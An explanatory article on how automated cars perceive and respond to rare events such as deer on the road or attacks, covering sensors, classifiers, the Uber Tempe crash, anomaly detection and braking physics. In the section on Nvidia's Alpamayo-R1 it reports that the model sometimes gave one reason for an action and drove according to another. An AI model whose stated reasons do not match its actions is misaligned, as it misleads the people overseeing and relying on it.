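# How automated cars fail in unexpected situations, from animals on the road to armed attack

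## What makes a situation unexpected for an automated car?

An automated car measures its surroundings, identifies what is there, predicts what is likely to move, and steers and brakes accordingly. Several American cities now have taxis that do this with nobody at the wheel. Their software learns much of its driving from recordings of traffic, and most recorded traffic is routine: other cars, people at crossings, an occasional badly parked van. The cars tend to have trouble with events that rarely appear in the recordings. Two such events make good test cases because they are hard for different reasons. One is a deer walking onto a two-lane road at dusk, and the other is an attack in which a person fires at the car or drops something on it from an overpass, or several people block its way and beat on it.

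### From the sensors to the brakes

An automated car works in a loop that repeats many times a second, starting with its sensors. Cameras supply colour and detail, but they measure distance poorly and work badly in rain or fog. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* reported that a car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had 29 cameras in late 2024. Radar measures distance and speed by sending out radio waves and timing the echoes, but its picture is too coarse to tell an old tyre from a living animal. Lidar times the reflections of millions of laser pulses to build an accurate three-dimensional map. Some cars also have microphones, mainly to pick up sirens. Makers disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Tesla dropped radar and relies on cameras, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "crutch".

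The software's first job, perception, is to merge these measurements into a list of objects, each with a position, a direction, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The labels come from deep neural networks, which are layered statistical models that learn from examples. Prediction then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning compares paths the car could take and picks one, balancing the risk of collision against traffic rules, progress and comfort. The steering, motor and brakes carry out the choice, and the process repeats with new measurements. Some newer systems combine most of these steps in one large network, but the three jobs are still useful for describing where a failure began.

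An error at one stage of the loop affects the stages after it. If perception misses an object, prediction never receives it. If perception labels a deer as a bush, the car predicts that the deer will stay still. The car also can't stop for everything to be safe, because, as Popular Science points out, a car that braked for every small branch or snowbank would not get far. It has to distinguish a branch from a small dog.

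Sometimes the system finds no path it rates as safe enough, a sensor fails, or the weather worsens. If a driver is available, the system can return control to them. A driverless car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. It may also contact remote assistance, staff elsewhere who answer queries from the car or suggest a path but normally don't steer it.

### Who is driving?

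Whether a driver is on hand depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineers' standards body, grades cars from 0 to 5:

- At Level 0 the system can warn the driver and no more.
- At Level 1 it helps with either steering or speed.
- At Level 2 it handles both while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) belongs here.
- At Level 3 it does the whole task of driving within set limits. The human may look away but must take over on request.
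- At Level 4 it needs no human standby within its limits. Driverless taxis are Level 4.
- At Level 5 it would drive anywhere that a person could.

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 and below are driver assistance, while a car at Level 3 or above has an automated driving system and no human watching the road. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) describes the driver as the fail-safe at Level 3 and below. That is fair, but it groups drivers who must catch errors unprompted with drivers who may wait for a request to take over. Both arrangements have a weakness. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in an essay from about 2017 that people whose attention has wandered often need much longer to reorient themselves than events allow.

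Public debate often mixes driverless cars with cars that a human must supervise. The Popular Science article has "driverless" in its title, but it opens with a Tesla that hit a deer at speed without braking. The owner said Full Self-Driving was on, which meant the driver was still responsible for watching the road. The article discusses this crash alongside one in which a Waymo killed a dog, although William Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor interviewed for the article, calls the difference between the two companies' systems "night and day". Riggs places Tesla's product somewhere between Levels 2 and 3, but the SAE scale has no level between them, and a car that a human must supervise is Level 2. The Tesla crash is useful evidence about what a camera-based perception system can miss, but weak evidence about how often a driverless taxi would hit a deer.

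### Inside the domain, outside the data

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its makers designed it to drive. A company can avoid many difficulties by leaving snow, motorways or unlit country roads out of the domain. It cannot exclude animals or attackers in the same way, because the domain describes driving conditions, and a deer or a man with a gun can appear when all of those conditions are met, such as on a dry city street in the middle of the afternoon.

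Such an event can be inside the domain and still be out-of-distribution, or unlike the data used to train the model. The model still produces an output, which may look just like a good answer but can't be assumed to be reliable. Even a familiar kind of object can be out-of-distribution if its pose, lighting or background is unlike the training data. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, suggested to Popular Science that the Tesla's cameras had captured a "feature-poor" image of a small grey deer against grey pavement, in line with the road markings. He and Riggs both thought the networks might have trained on too few deer from that angle. Their explanation is an informed guess from outside the company.

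Engineers call such events the long tail. There are very many kinds, each rare, but together they turn up regularly. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each happens, on average, once in 100 million miles of driving. A car then meets some odd event about every 10,000 miles. If the events fall at random, a fleet that drives 100 million miles and records everything will still have missed about 37% of the kinds (the chance of seeing none when the average is one is 1/*e*, or 0.37). At that point, it will still meet a new kind about every 27,000 miles. More driving would reduce the number of unseen kinds, but more and more slowly.

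Real crash records also contain few examples of rare causes. To catalogue things that can make an automated car fail, Saffary and colleagues began with a public database that held 588 crash reports in December 2022. The reports clustered around a few causes, so the researchers added cases from news headlines, memorable accidents and their own experience. They argued that a purely data-driven list risks covering only what has already happened. They later checked the catalogue against 117 further reports from California. This was a sensible check on the common causes but could only be a weak one on the rare causes, because crash reports seldom include them.

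### Object, behaviour, purpose

A situation can be unexpected because it contains an unfamiliar object, in which case the fault begins in perception. Which objects are unfamiliar depends on where the system's training data came from. The standard example is the kangaroo, which is familiar to Australian drivers but may have no label in a system that learned to drive in California. In Suncorp Group's *Aussie Drivers on a collision course with wildlife this winter*, the Australian insurer AAMI counts more than 24,000 claims for wildlife collisions in 2025 and attributes over 80% of collisions to kangaroos. Everyday objects can also be unfamiliar to a system. Riggs recalled a Level 4 vehicle that failed to recognise a trailer hitched behind a truck.

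An automated car may detect a deer and label it correctly but fail to predict what it does next. Suppose the deer is crossing the road at a steady trot. The prediction system gives most weight to the path that takes it off the road, so the planner slows the car only slightly. Then the deer takes fright and turns back. At 45 mph, a car covers about 20 metres a second and needs close to 30 metres to stop on dry tarmac, even if the brakes act instantly, so it cannot stop in time if the deer turns back one second before the car would reach it. Saffary and colleagues note that edge cases often arise from an unusual variation in an otherwise typical scene, and that developers rarely train against them. Training on records of how deer move might help, and so would a planner that kept a wider margin around any animal, but more pictures of deer would not help much.

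A situation can also be unexpected because of what someone intends to do. When a man on an overpass is about to drop an object onto the road, the man, the bridge and the object may all be familiar to the car, and he may move like anyone else on a bridge until he lets go. No sensor measures his intent, so the car could only infer it from weak evidence. Nearly everyone who stands on an overpass holding something is holding a phone or a bag, and a car that braked hard beneath each of them would endanger the traffic behind it.

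Hostile purpose also comes in milder forms. Brooks asked in his essay whether people might tease driverless cars by pretending to step off the kerb, something that they do not try with human drivers for fear of the consequences. The example is a small one, but it exposes a real difference from the deer. The animal does not adapt to the car's caution, whereas a person can learn what makes the car stop and use it. (Saffary and colleagues call all the elements in their catalogue "adversarial", including failed sensors and poor maintenance. The word there means anything that may contribute to a failure, and does not imply an enemy.)

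### Rare on the road and rare in the data

It is misleading to call crashes involving animals rare, as people tend to call all these events. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research body linked to the American motoring club, published its latest national estimate in October 2026. Potter's *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year* reports the estimate as an average of 353,800 police-reported crashes a year between 2020 and 2024, with 49,725 people injured and 277 killed. The plan for the study, the AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026), covers large animals and includes crashes that happen when a driver tries to avoid one. An earlier query by the foundation gave about 350,000 crashes for 2017, so the problem was already about as large then.

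Insurance figures are much higher than the police figure. The insurer State Farm estimated more than 1.6 million claims across the industry in the twelve months to June 2026, or odds of 1 in 145 that a driver would hit an animal, according to CollisionWeek's *State Farm Paid $1.9 Billion in Animal Collision Claims* (2026). Part of the gap arises because the claims include damage by rodents that chew wires, which State Farm (2025) noted in its release for the previous year. But deer made up more than 1.1 million of the 1.7 million claims in that release, so rodents cannot account for most of the gap. Many drivers who hit a deer evidently call their insurer and not the police. The insurers' figure is the better guide to how often cars hit animals at all, though the police figure is better for serious crashes.

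Animal collisions are common but scarce in training data, partly because they are spread over so many miles. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, or roughly two million miles for every animal claim and nine million for every police-reported animal crash. La Opinión's *EE.UU. registra más de 350,000 choques con animales al año* (2026) cites the foundation's study as finding that 62% of the crashes happen in rural areas, about 70% at night, dawn or dusk, and half in the Midwest. Companies have developed driverless taxis in cities, several of them in the dry Southwest. In State Farm's 2025 figures, a driver's odds of an animal collision were 1 in 40 in West Virginia but 1 in 577 in Arizona, where Waymo opened its first driverless service.

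A fleet will pass many more deer than it hits, and those sightings are also training data. But most of them will show an animal standing beside the road, which is an easier case than one in the headlights. Carmakers seldom publish what their training sets contain, so the claim that animals are scarce in them rests largely on this kind of reasoning and on the judgement of outsiders such as Mitra and Riggs.

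A company that wants more recordings of deer can drive where and when deer are common. Wisconsin DOT's *2025 deer fact sheet* records 17,795 deer crashes in that state in one year, 14% of all its crashes, with a peak in October and November. A few cars on Wisconsin's country roads in those months would record a useful number of encounters. Shootings at cars are rare on the road and rarer still in the recordings, and they don't occur reliably in any season or county, so a company can't send out a fleet to record real ones.

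With a deer, much depends on time and distance. Can the system detect a large animal at dusk early enough to act, even if it cannot identify the species? How far should planning rely on the deer's predicted path when it may turn around? If it is too late to stop, should the car stay in its lane and hit the deer, or leave the lane and risk hitting a tree or another car?

An attack raises doubts about both how the car detects danger and how it responds. The sensors may detect no trace of a bullet, and an object falling from an overpass may be in view for only about a second. People surrounding the car are easy to detect, and the usual response is to stop and wait for them to move. It is unclear what the car should do if they came to attack the riders and do not intend to move.

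## How does the car recognise something it hardly met in training?

A car can avoid a deer without identifying it as a deer. It has to detect that something solid is in or near its path, estimate how far away it is and predict where it is going. Identifying the object helps mainly with that prediction. If the training data contained few deer, avoiding one depends in large part on how much the software can do without identifying the animal.

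### What the sensors pick up from a deer at night

On an unlit road, a camera relies mostly on light from the car's own headlights. A deer beyond their reach shows up as a few dim pixels. Its outline becomes visible closer in, but a grey or brown coat contrasts little with the road, and the glare of oncoming headlights can hide the animal completely. The software also has to estimate the animal's distance indirectly, from its apparent size, the point where its feet meet the road, or how the image changes as the car moves.

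Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it. Each returning pulse gives a point in space, accurate to a few centimetres, but the points thin out with distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, and a deer standing side-on fills a rectangle 1.5 metres long and 1 metre high, nearly 70 beams hit the deer at 30 metres and about six at 100 metres. Six points that recur in the same place are good evidence of an object, but they aren't enough to tell a deer from a shrub. Heavy rain, fog and spray also reflect the pulses, which hides some objects and creates false ones.

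Radar works in the dark too, and fog hardly affects it. A deer's body reflects radio waves, though more weakly than a car's metal. The animal is hard to pick out because radar measures speed along the line from the sensor to the object, and a deer walking straight across the road has almost none in that direction. Once the software has subtracted the car's own speed, the echo resembles one from a signpost or a manhole cover. Roads are full of such echoes, so radar software often gives them little weight.

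A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off. At night a deer is usually warmer than its surroundings and appears as a bright shape, often well beyond the reach of the headlights. The contrast is weaker on a summer evening, when the tarmac is still warm, and for animals whose thick fur holds in body heat. Windscreen glass blocks the infrared wavelengths it detects, so the camera has to be mounted outside. Thermal images are also coarse. *Endangered Alert* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes a roadside system in Queensland that warns drivers of cassowaries, large, endangered flightless birds. Its thermal camera, used at night, has 640 by 480 pixels, about a seventeenth as many as each of the system's two ordinary cameras.

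Measured comparisons of these sensors on the same target at night are scarce, but a fatal crash provides one, involving a person rather than a deer. In March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and its lidar 0.4 seconds later, when the car was still about 100 metres away. On the forward camera's recording she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, at less than 40 metres. The video probably makes the road look darker than it was, because investigators who went there at the same hour could see much further than a dashboard recording suggested. Radar and lidar gave the software more than three extra seconds, but it failed to make use of them because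 of how it labelled objects.

### A fixed list of names

After grouping the pixels and points into objects, the software gives each object a label. The classifier chooses it from a list that engineers fixed before training. For an input *x* it computes a raw score *f*ᵢ(*x*) for every class *i* on the list, and the softmax function then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*))

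The class probabilities always add up to one. If the classes are car, pedestrian, cyclist and horse, and a moose steps onto the road, the classifier must divide all the probability among those four, and most of it will probably go to "horse". It has no output for "none of these". Researchers call this a closed-set classifier, as opposed to an open-set classifier, which can also report an unknown object. Many detectors also have a "background" option, but labelling the moose "background" is worse than labelling it "horse", because the software then discards the detection.

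Mistaking a moose for a horse would be harmless, since a car should avoid both. Problems arise when the closest available label leads to wrong assumptions about the object, or when no label scores high enough for the detector to report an object at all.

Published animal detectors have recognised few kinds of animal. *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta, Chand and Kavati, 2020) describes a warning system for Indian roads, built on a network trained with a general collection of labelled photographs. The system covered nine animals: cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. It did not cover deer, although the paper mentions that they turn up on Indian roads. On dashcam footage from several countries, the network found 83% of the cows and 86% of the dogs, and about 13% of its cow detections were wrong. Both animals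 had thousands of training examples. A moving car would miss fewer than one cow in six because it gets many frames in which to find each one, but the frames are not independent, since a cow that blends into a hedge in one frame usually does so in the next.

Adding classes would help if there were examples to train on. In nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, one label covers every animal from rats to deer. Annotators gave that label to about 790 of the nearly 1.2 million boxes they drew in the training and validation data, or 0.07%. The same animal gets a new box in each frame, so there are far fewer individual animals than boxes. The dataset's standard detection test leaves out the animal class.

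The cassowary project faced the same shortage. In an average week its roadside cameras recorded more than 60,000 vehicles and 17 cassowaries. Li and colleagues therefore first made artificial examples by cutting cassowaries out of web pictures and blending them into photographs of the road. They trained a small detector on these and installed it. A larger model that matches images with text then labelled the pictures the detector sent back, and the team retrained the detector on them nine times during the trial. To help the larger model find such an unfamiliar bird, they also had it search for related names, such as "flightless bird". In a check on 19 ordinary kinds of object, this improved detection for 17 but worsened it for sheep and cows, because related names such as "llama" and "ibex" brought in the wrong animals. The method is practical for a single species on a single stretch of road,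 but a taxi fleet would have to repeat it for every animal that might matter, including ones nobody had anticipated.

### Solid but unnamed

Software can also detect an object before identifying it. It divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether something solid fills each one. A lidar pulse that comes back from 40 metres away is evidence that the cell at 40 metres is full and that the cells it crossed are empty. The planner then keeps the car out of the full cells, whether they contain a moose or a fallen wardrobe.

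This removes the need for a complete list, and it is probably the best protection a car has against an animal its makers left out. But steam, spray, long grass and drifting plastic bags can also fill cells, so the software still has to do some classification to dismiss them. Geometry also doesn't show how an animal is likely to behave. In *What self-driving cars can't recognize*, a 2019 newspaper article, Danny Shapiro, then head of the chip maker Nvidia's automotive business, said that a system never trained on an animal would register that something was there but would have "no idea how it's going to behave".

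Volvo found in Australia that an assumption about how animals move can also cause errors in measuring distance. The company had developed its large-animal detection in Sweden, mainly for moose. In 2017 its technical manager in Australia, David Pickett, told the country's public broadcaster that kangaroos confused the system because it used the ground as its reference. A camera can estimate an animal's distance from the point where its feet touch the road, but this fails when the animal is in the air. If the camera is 1.3 metres above the ground and a kangaroo 30 metres ahead is half a metre into the air, the line from the camera past its feet meets the road almost 49 metres away, so the animal appears to be there. When it lands, it appears to jump about 19 metres closer. More pictures of kangaroos would help the system identify the animal but would not correct this error. Measuring the range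 directly would, because that doesn't depend on where the feet are.

In October 2024, a Tesla struck a deer that was standing still in the car's lane. *Watch Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Just Flat Out Fail to See a Deer* (DeMattia, 2024) describes the owner's dashcam video, which shows the deer lit by the headlights on a clearly marked highway at night, with little traffic. The car doesn't brake, swerve or sound an alert, and the owner said it didn't stop after the impact either. The video shows no sign that he tried to intervene.

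Nobody outside Tesla knows the cause. William Riggs told Popular Science that he would not be surprised by the crash if the software could not recognise a deer and also lacked its precise distance and speed. In a car with lidar, those are separate failures, because lidar can still measure the deer's position in the lane when the classifier has no label for it. A car that has only cameras gets both the label and the distance from the same images, so one poor image can spoil both. Tesla has described a network that uses camera images to estimate which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. Either that network failed to detect the deer, or a later stage discounted what it detected.

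The owner also wrote, in posts quoted by Futurism's *Guy whose Tesla just obliterated an animal*, that the car had been making a dozen false stops a day. A detector reports an obstacle when its score passes a threshold, and raising that threshold to prevent false stops makes it miss more real obstacles. If a car often brakes for nothing and also fails to brake for a deer, its scores do not separate real obstacles from imaginary ones well enough, and moving the threshold will only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. The evidence here is one owner's word and one video, which is enough to justify asking Tesla for data but not much more.

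### Tempe: the label that kept changing

In Tempe, the car's sensors worked. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, if unknown, "other". The NTSB used the recorded data to reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg as she walked across the lanes towards the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
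| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from the typical goal of objects with that label and from the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where it had already been. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It could not measure speed without them, so it treated Herzberg as stationary each time her label changed. If the new label lasted long enough for another history to build up, the software assumed that she was travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.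 A line through all her positions, including those the software had ignored, would have led straight into the car's path.

The Uber test car that hit Elaine Herzberg in 2018 never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. The road itself was familiar, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

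A correct prediction would have helped even quite late. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and built it up gradually. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from nearly 45 mph, and it was about 48 metres from Herzberg when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second before braking. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in during that second. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

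The software had an "other" label for unknown objects, which closed-set classifiers lack. Here the label did harm, because the software gave these objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and counted them as obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path. It would have handled a deer no better than it handled Herzberg, since its list of classes included no animals and deer do not keep to crosswalks. An "other" label is useful only if the later stages of the software allow for unknown objects to move.

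After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported. This is Uber's own claim about a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unfamiliar object. Volvo, which had built the car, simulated the crash with the car's standard emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that a driver-assistance feature sold to the public might have done better than Uber's system. *What self-driving cars can't recognize* notes that the safety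 reports of Waymo, Aurora, Cruise and Ford from 2018 and 2019 all mentioned people crossing in the middle of a block, while Uber's did not.

### Scoring the unfamiliar

Keeping the history limits the damage a wrong label can do. A warning that the label is probably wrong would be better still, and the easiest way to get one is to reuse the classifier's own scores.

The simplest warning signal is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the *p*ᵢ. If even the best label gets only 50%, the software flags the object as possibly unfamiliar. A later alternative, the energy score, works directly on the raw scores:

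*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σᵢ exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)/*T*)

*T* is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. A familiar object usually gives at least one large raw score, which makes the energy strongly negative. If all the raw scores are low, the energy is closer to zero or positive, and the software flags the object as unfamiliar. The table below gives invented scores for a classifier with three classes, with *T* = 1.

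| Object | Raw scores: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| Deer, no clear favourite | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | −2.7 |
| Deer, low scores but one clear favourite | 3, −5, −6 | 0.9995 | −3.0 |
| Deer that scores like a cyclist | 1, 2, 10 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |

If softmax flags any probability below 0.9 and the energy score flags any energy above −5, both methods catch the deer whose scores have no clear favourite. Only the energy score catches the deer with low scores and a clear favourite. That deer's raw scores are each 7 lower than the ordinary car's, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it gives the same probability, 0.9995. Neither method catches the deer that scores like a cyclist, because both use only the raw scores, and these are as high as a real cyclist's would be.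 Any evidence that the object was a deer is lost before either calculation starts. Training does little to prevent this, because it rewards the network for confident, correct answers about the objects in the data and does not penalise confident answers about anything else.

Researchers compare such methods on photographs in which someone has marked the strange objects pixel by pixel. They commonly report two figures. Average precision, out of 100, is high if the pixels a method scores as most suspicious belong to strange objects. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels the method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the strange ones. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, calls Fishyscapes a pioneering benchmark of this kind. Its Static part has objects pasted into street scenes, and its Lost & Found part has photographs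 of real objects left on the road.

Benchmark scores have risen a lot. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 26.8 on Static and 40.3 on Lost & Found for maximum softmax probability, a method from 2017, and 95.3 and 93.1 for its own method. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports 98.0 on Static. It also compares methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark with one track for strange objects anywhere in the scene and one for obstacles on the road. In that comparison, a method from 2022 scores 49.1 on the first track and 5.0 on the second. The best scores on the two tracks are now 96.6, for the paper's own method, and 95.3, for one from 2025.

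CODA is a closer test of what a car has to do. It contains 1,500 real driving scenes with objects that ordinary training sets lack, and a detector has to find each object and draw a box around it. When researchers released it in 2022, standard detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved an average recall of no more than 12.8%, so they missed most of what they were supposed to find. Those detectors are now old and the figure is out of date, but it still shows that a detector can do well on ordinary traffic and badly on unfamiliar objects.

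The high scores should be read with some caution, because figures are not always comparable between papers. *OoDDINO* lists a score of 22.7 on Lost & Found for a method called SML, while Mu and colleagues list 36.6. Mu and colleagues also raise a more serious objection, which is that most methods respond to unusual texture. Their training examples often consist of foreign objects pasted onto roads, so the models learn to find surfaces that do not match the scene. They can then miss a traffic cone in the middle of a lane because cones are common at the roadside. Mu and colleagues made more than 6,000 training images by moving ordinary street objects onto the road, and their model learned to take position into account. This made it worse at detecting small, isolated objects, and it scored 77.8 on Lost & Found, compared with 93.6 for the best method in their comparison. A grey deer on grey tarmac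 may be difficult for both kinds of model, since its texture is unremarkable and it looks small from a distance.

Strange objects also occupy very little of the scene. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses a lidar benchmark with 1,960 scans and nearly 194 million points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalies. That averages about 45 anomalous points out of 99,000 per scan. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary points would produce nearly 1,000 false positives per scan. Software can discard many of these by requiring flagged points to form a compact cluster and persist from scan to scan, but a deer 100 metres away produces a cluster of only about six points, which the same filter could discard.

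### Judging what a scene means

An anomaly score doesn't show whether an unusual object is dangerous. A moose and a floating plastic bag may both get high scores. Some scenes also confuse a car even though every object in them is familiar. Tesla cars have reacted to switched-off traffic lights carried on the back of a truck, and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such a scene a semantic anomaly. The classifier may label every object correctly, but the unusual combination leads the car to do the wrong thing.

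One remedy is to add a language model, trained on a great deal of text about what trucks and billboards are for. In a test in a driving simulator, an object detector turned each camera image into a written list of objects and their locations, and the language model then reasoned step by step about whether any of them could mislead the car. This monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, while two conventional methods caught 48% and 30%. Fifteen of the anomalies were out-of-place objects, chosen from a set of five that included an elephant, and the monitor caught all 15.

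The monitor also raised false alarms on 22% of the ordinary observations. It checked the scene twice a second, so it raised a false alarm about every two seconds, too often for passengers to tolerate. The object detector caused most of these, sometimes by reporting billboards that did not exist. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied correct descriptions instead, the monitor caught every anomaly and its false alarms fell to 8%. However, it flagged only 9% of the object detector's mistakes. A method based on the detector's uncertainty flagged 80%, but also raised false alarms on nearly half of the correct detections. A language model that works from a written list cannot check that list against the scene, so if the detector misses a deer, the model will assess the road as if it were empty.

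Large language models can also be too slow for a moving car. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, reached over the internet, took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason about a scene. A car at 45 mph covers about 380 metres in that time. The researchers therefore split the work between a fast model and a slow one. The fast one, a small language model, converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software compares this embedding with stored ones from ordinary driving and raises an alarm if none is similar. The alarm starts the slow model, and until its answer arrives, the planner keeps to movements that leave all its fallback options open, which usually means slowing down.

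The smallest model took 0.028 seconds to produce an embedding, in which time a car at 45 mph travels a little over half a metre. It caught 69% of anomalies. The best detection result in the paper, 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, came from a model that took 0.32 seconds, which is still quick enough to be useful. Both results relied on perfect scene descriptions taken from the simulator. Sinha and colleagues also tried making the embedding directly from the camera image. That worked well until they removed from the stored examples the routes on which anomalies appeared. False alarms then rose from 5% to 57%, because an unfamiliar street now looked like an anomaly. The evidence for the full system, with the slow model and the fallback plans, comes from small drones. In 500 simulated flights, the drones always reached the fallback that the language model had picked, while a planner that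 ignored the language model's delay did so in 23%.

Newer systems put the reasoning inside the driving model. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in images from several cameras, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and produces a path for the next six seconds or so. This takes 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels about two metres. Nvidia has run the model in a car on city streets. Much of the effort went into the explanations used for training. Many explanations in earlier datasets gave vague advice, such as to be cautious. Some cited events that had not happened yet, because the writer had watched the whole clip. Each of Nvidia's explanations must link a specific decision to something already visible.

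The model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that only predicts paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These gains are sizeable, but they are relative figures from the maker's own tests, and three-quarters of the close encounters remained. The results also cover difficult driving in general, with no separate result for animals. Further training made the model's explanations match the car's actions 37% more often, which means the model had sometimes given one reason and driven according to another.

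EMMA, a research model that Waymo presented in 2024, was built on Google's Gemini and planned a path directly from camera images. Waymo's researchers reported that it could handle only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a great deal of computing. In December 2025 the company described a design for its taxis that resembles the one proposed by Sinha and colleagues. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions, while a slower vision-language model, trained with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, the fast component may find enough free space to drive past a burning vehicle, while the slower one can identify the fire as a reason to take another route. The description did not include how often the slower model is right.

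Independent tests give some reason to doubt vision-language models. Mu and colleagues argue that these models have no explicit representation of how objects are arranged in space, and so struggle to judge whether a thing belongs where it is. The car mostly needs to know whether a deer is on the verge or in the lane. In 2025 Xie and colleagues published DriveBench, which tested twelve such models on questions about driving scenes. When they degraded the images, or removed them and left only the text of the question, the models often still gave plausible answers, drawn from general knowledge about roads. A model can therefore give a sensible reason for slowing down near a deer without having found one in the image, or a sensible reason for driving on when a deer is there.

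## Once an animal is seen, should the car brake, swerve or hit it?

A car's stopping distance depends on its speed *v*, the delay *t* before the brakes take effect, and the deceleration *a*:

*d* = *v t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car moving at speed *v* travels a distance *v t* during the delay *t* before it brakes, then *v*²/(2*a*) while braking at deceleration *a*. In a firm stop on a dry road, *a* is about 7 metres per second squared.

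Suppose a car is doing 55 mph (24.6 metres per second) when a deer comes into view 60 metres ahead. If the brakes act after 0.5 seconds, the car travels 12.3 metres before braking and 43.2 metres while braking, so it stops in about 56 metres, just short of the deer. If they act after 1.5 seconds, the car has only 23 metres left for braking and hits the deer at about 38 mph. Braking is still worthwhile, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, and the car has lost more than half of that energy by the time it hits the deer.

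Suppose a car is doing 25 mph in town and a dog runs out 10 metres ahead. Even with the shorter delay, the car hits the dog at about 18 mph. With the longer one, it reaches the dog before the brakes act.

These delays are illustrative, and measured human reaction times vary with the situation. A quicker reaction saves the deer here but not the dog. Sight distance and approach speed often decide the outcome, and the car controls its approach speed. Solving the same equation for *v* gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance *d*:

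*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a d*) − *a t*

| Distance at which the animal appears | Highest safe speed, 0.5 s delay | Highest safe speed, 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 30 m | 39 mph | 28 mph |
| 60 m | 57 mph | 45 mph |
| 100 m | 76 mph | 63 mph |

If the deer is 60 metres away, driving 10 mph slower makes up for reacting one second later. The table assumes a dry road. If a wet road limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, stopping from 55 mph takes about 60 metres even if the car brakes immediately.

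State agencies give drivers the same rule in simpler terms. NH Fish and Game's *Brake for Moose* (2026) tells drivers to be able to stop within the zone of their headlights, and MaineDOT's *Wildlife Safety* gives similar advice. State of Maine's *Sharing the Road with Maine's Wildlife* adds that motorists can't react in time above 55 mph, but that depends on how far ahead they can see. An automated car could follow the rule exactly by using the range at which its sensors reliably detect a deer instead of the reach of its headlights. But the rule only covers animals that are in view. A deer in long grass beside the road can step out 10 metres ahead of any car, and drivers don't keep to 20 mph on country roads in case that happens.

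### Will it run, and which way?

When a deer is standing beside the road, the car has to judge whether it will move into the way. For *White-Tailed Deer Response to Vehicle Approach* (2014), Blackwell, Seamans and DeVault spent a year driving a pickup truck at night towards wild deer on or near the roads of a large NASA site in Ohio, at up to about 90 km/h. In the median case, the deer began to flee 4.6 seconds before the truck would have reached them, which is ample because a car at 55 mph with a half-second delay needs only 2.3 seconds' warning. But the responses varied greatly, and not every deer in a group reacted. How long before the truck's arrival the deer fled was unrelated to its speed or to the distance at which its approach began. Nothing the researchers measured helped predict which deer would run across in front of the truck.

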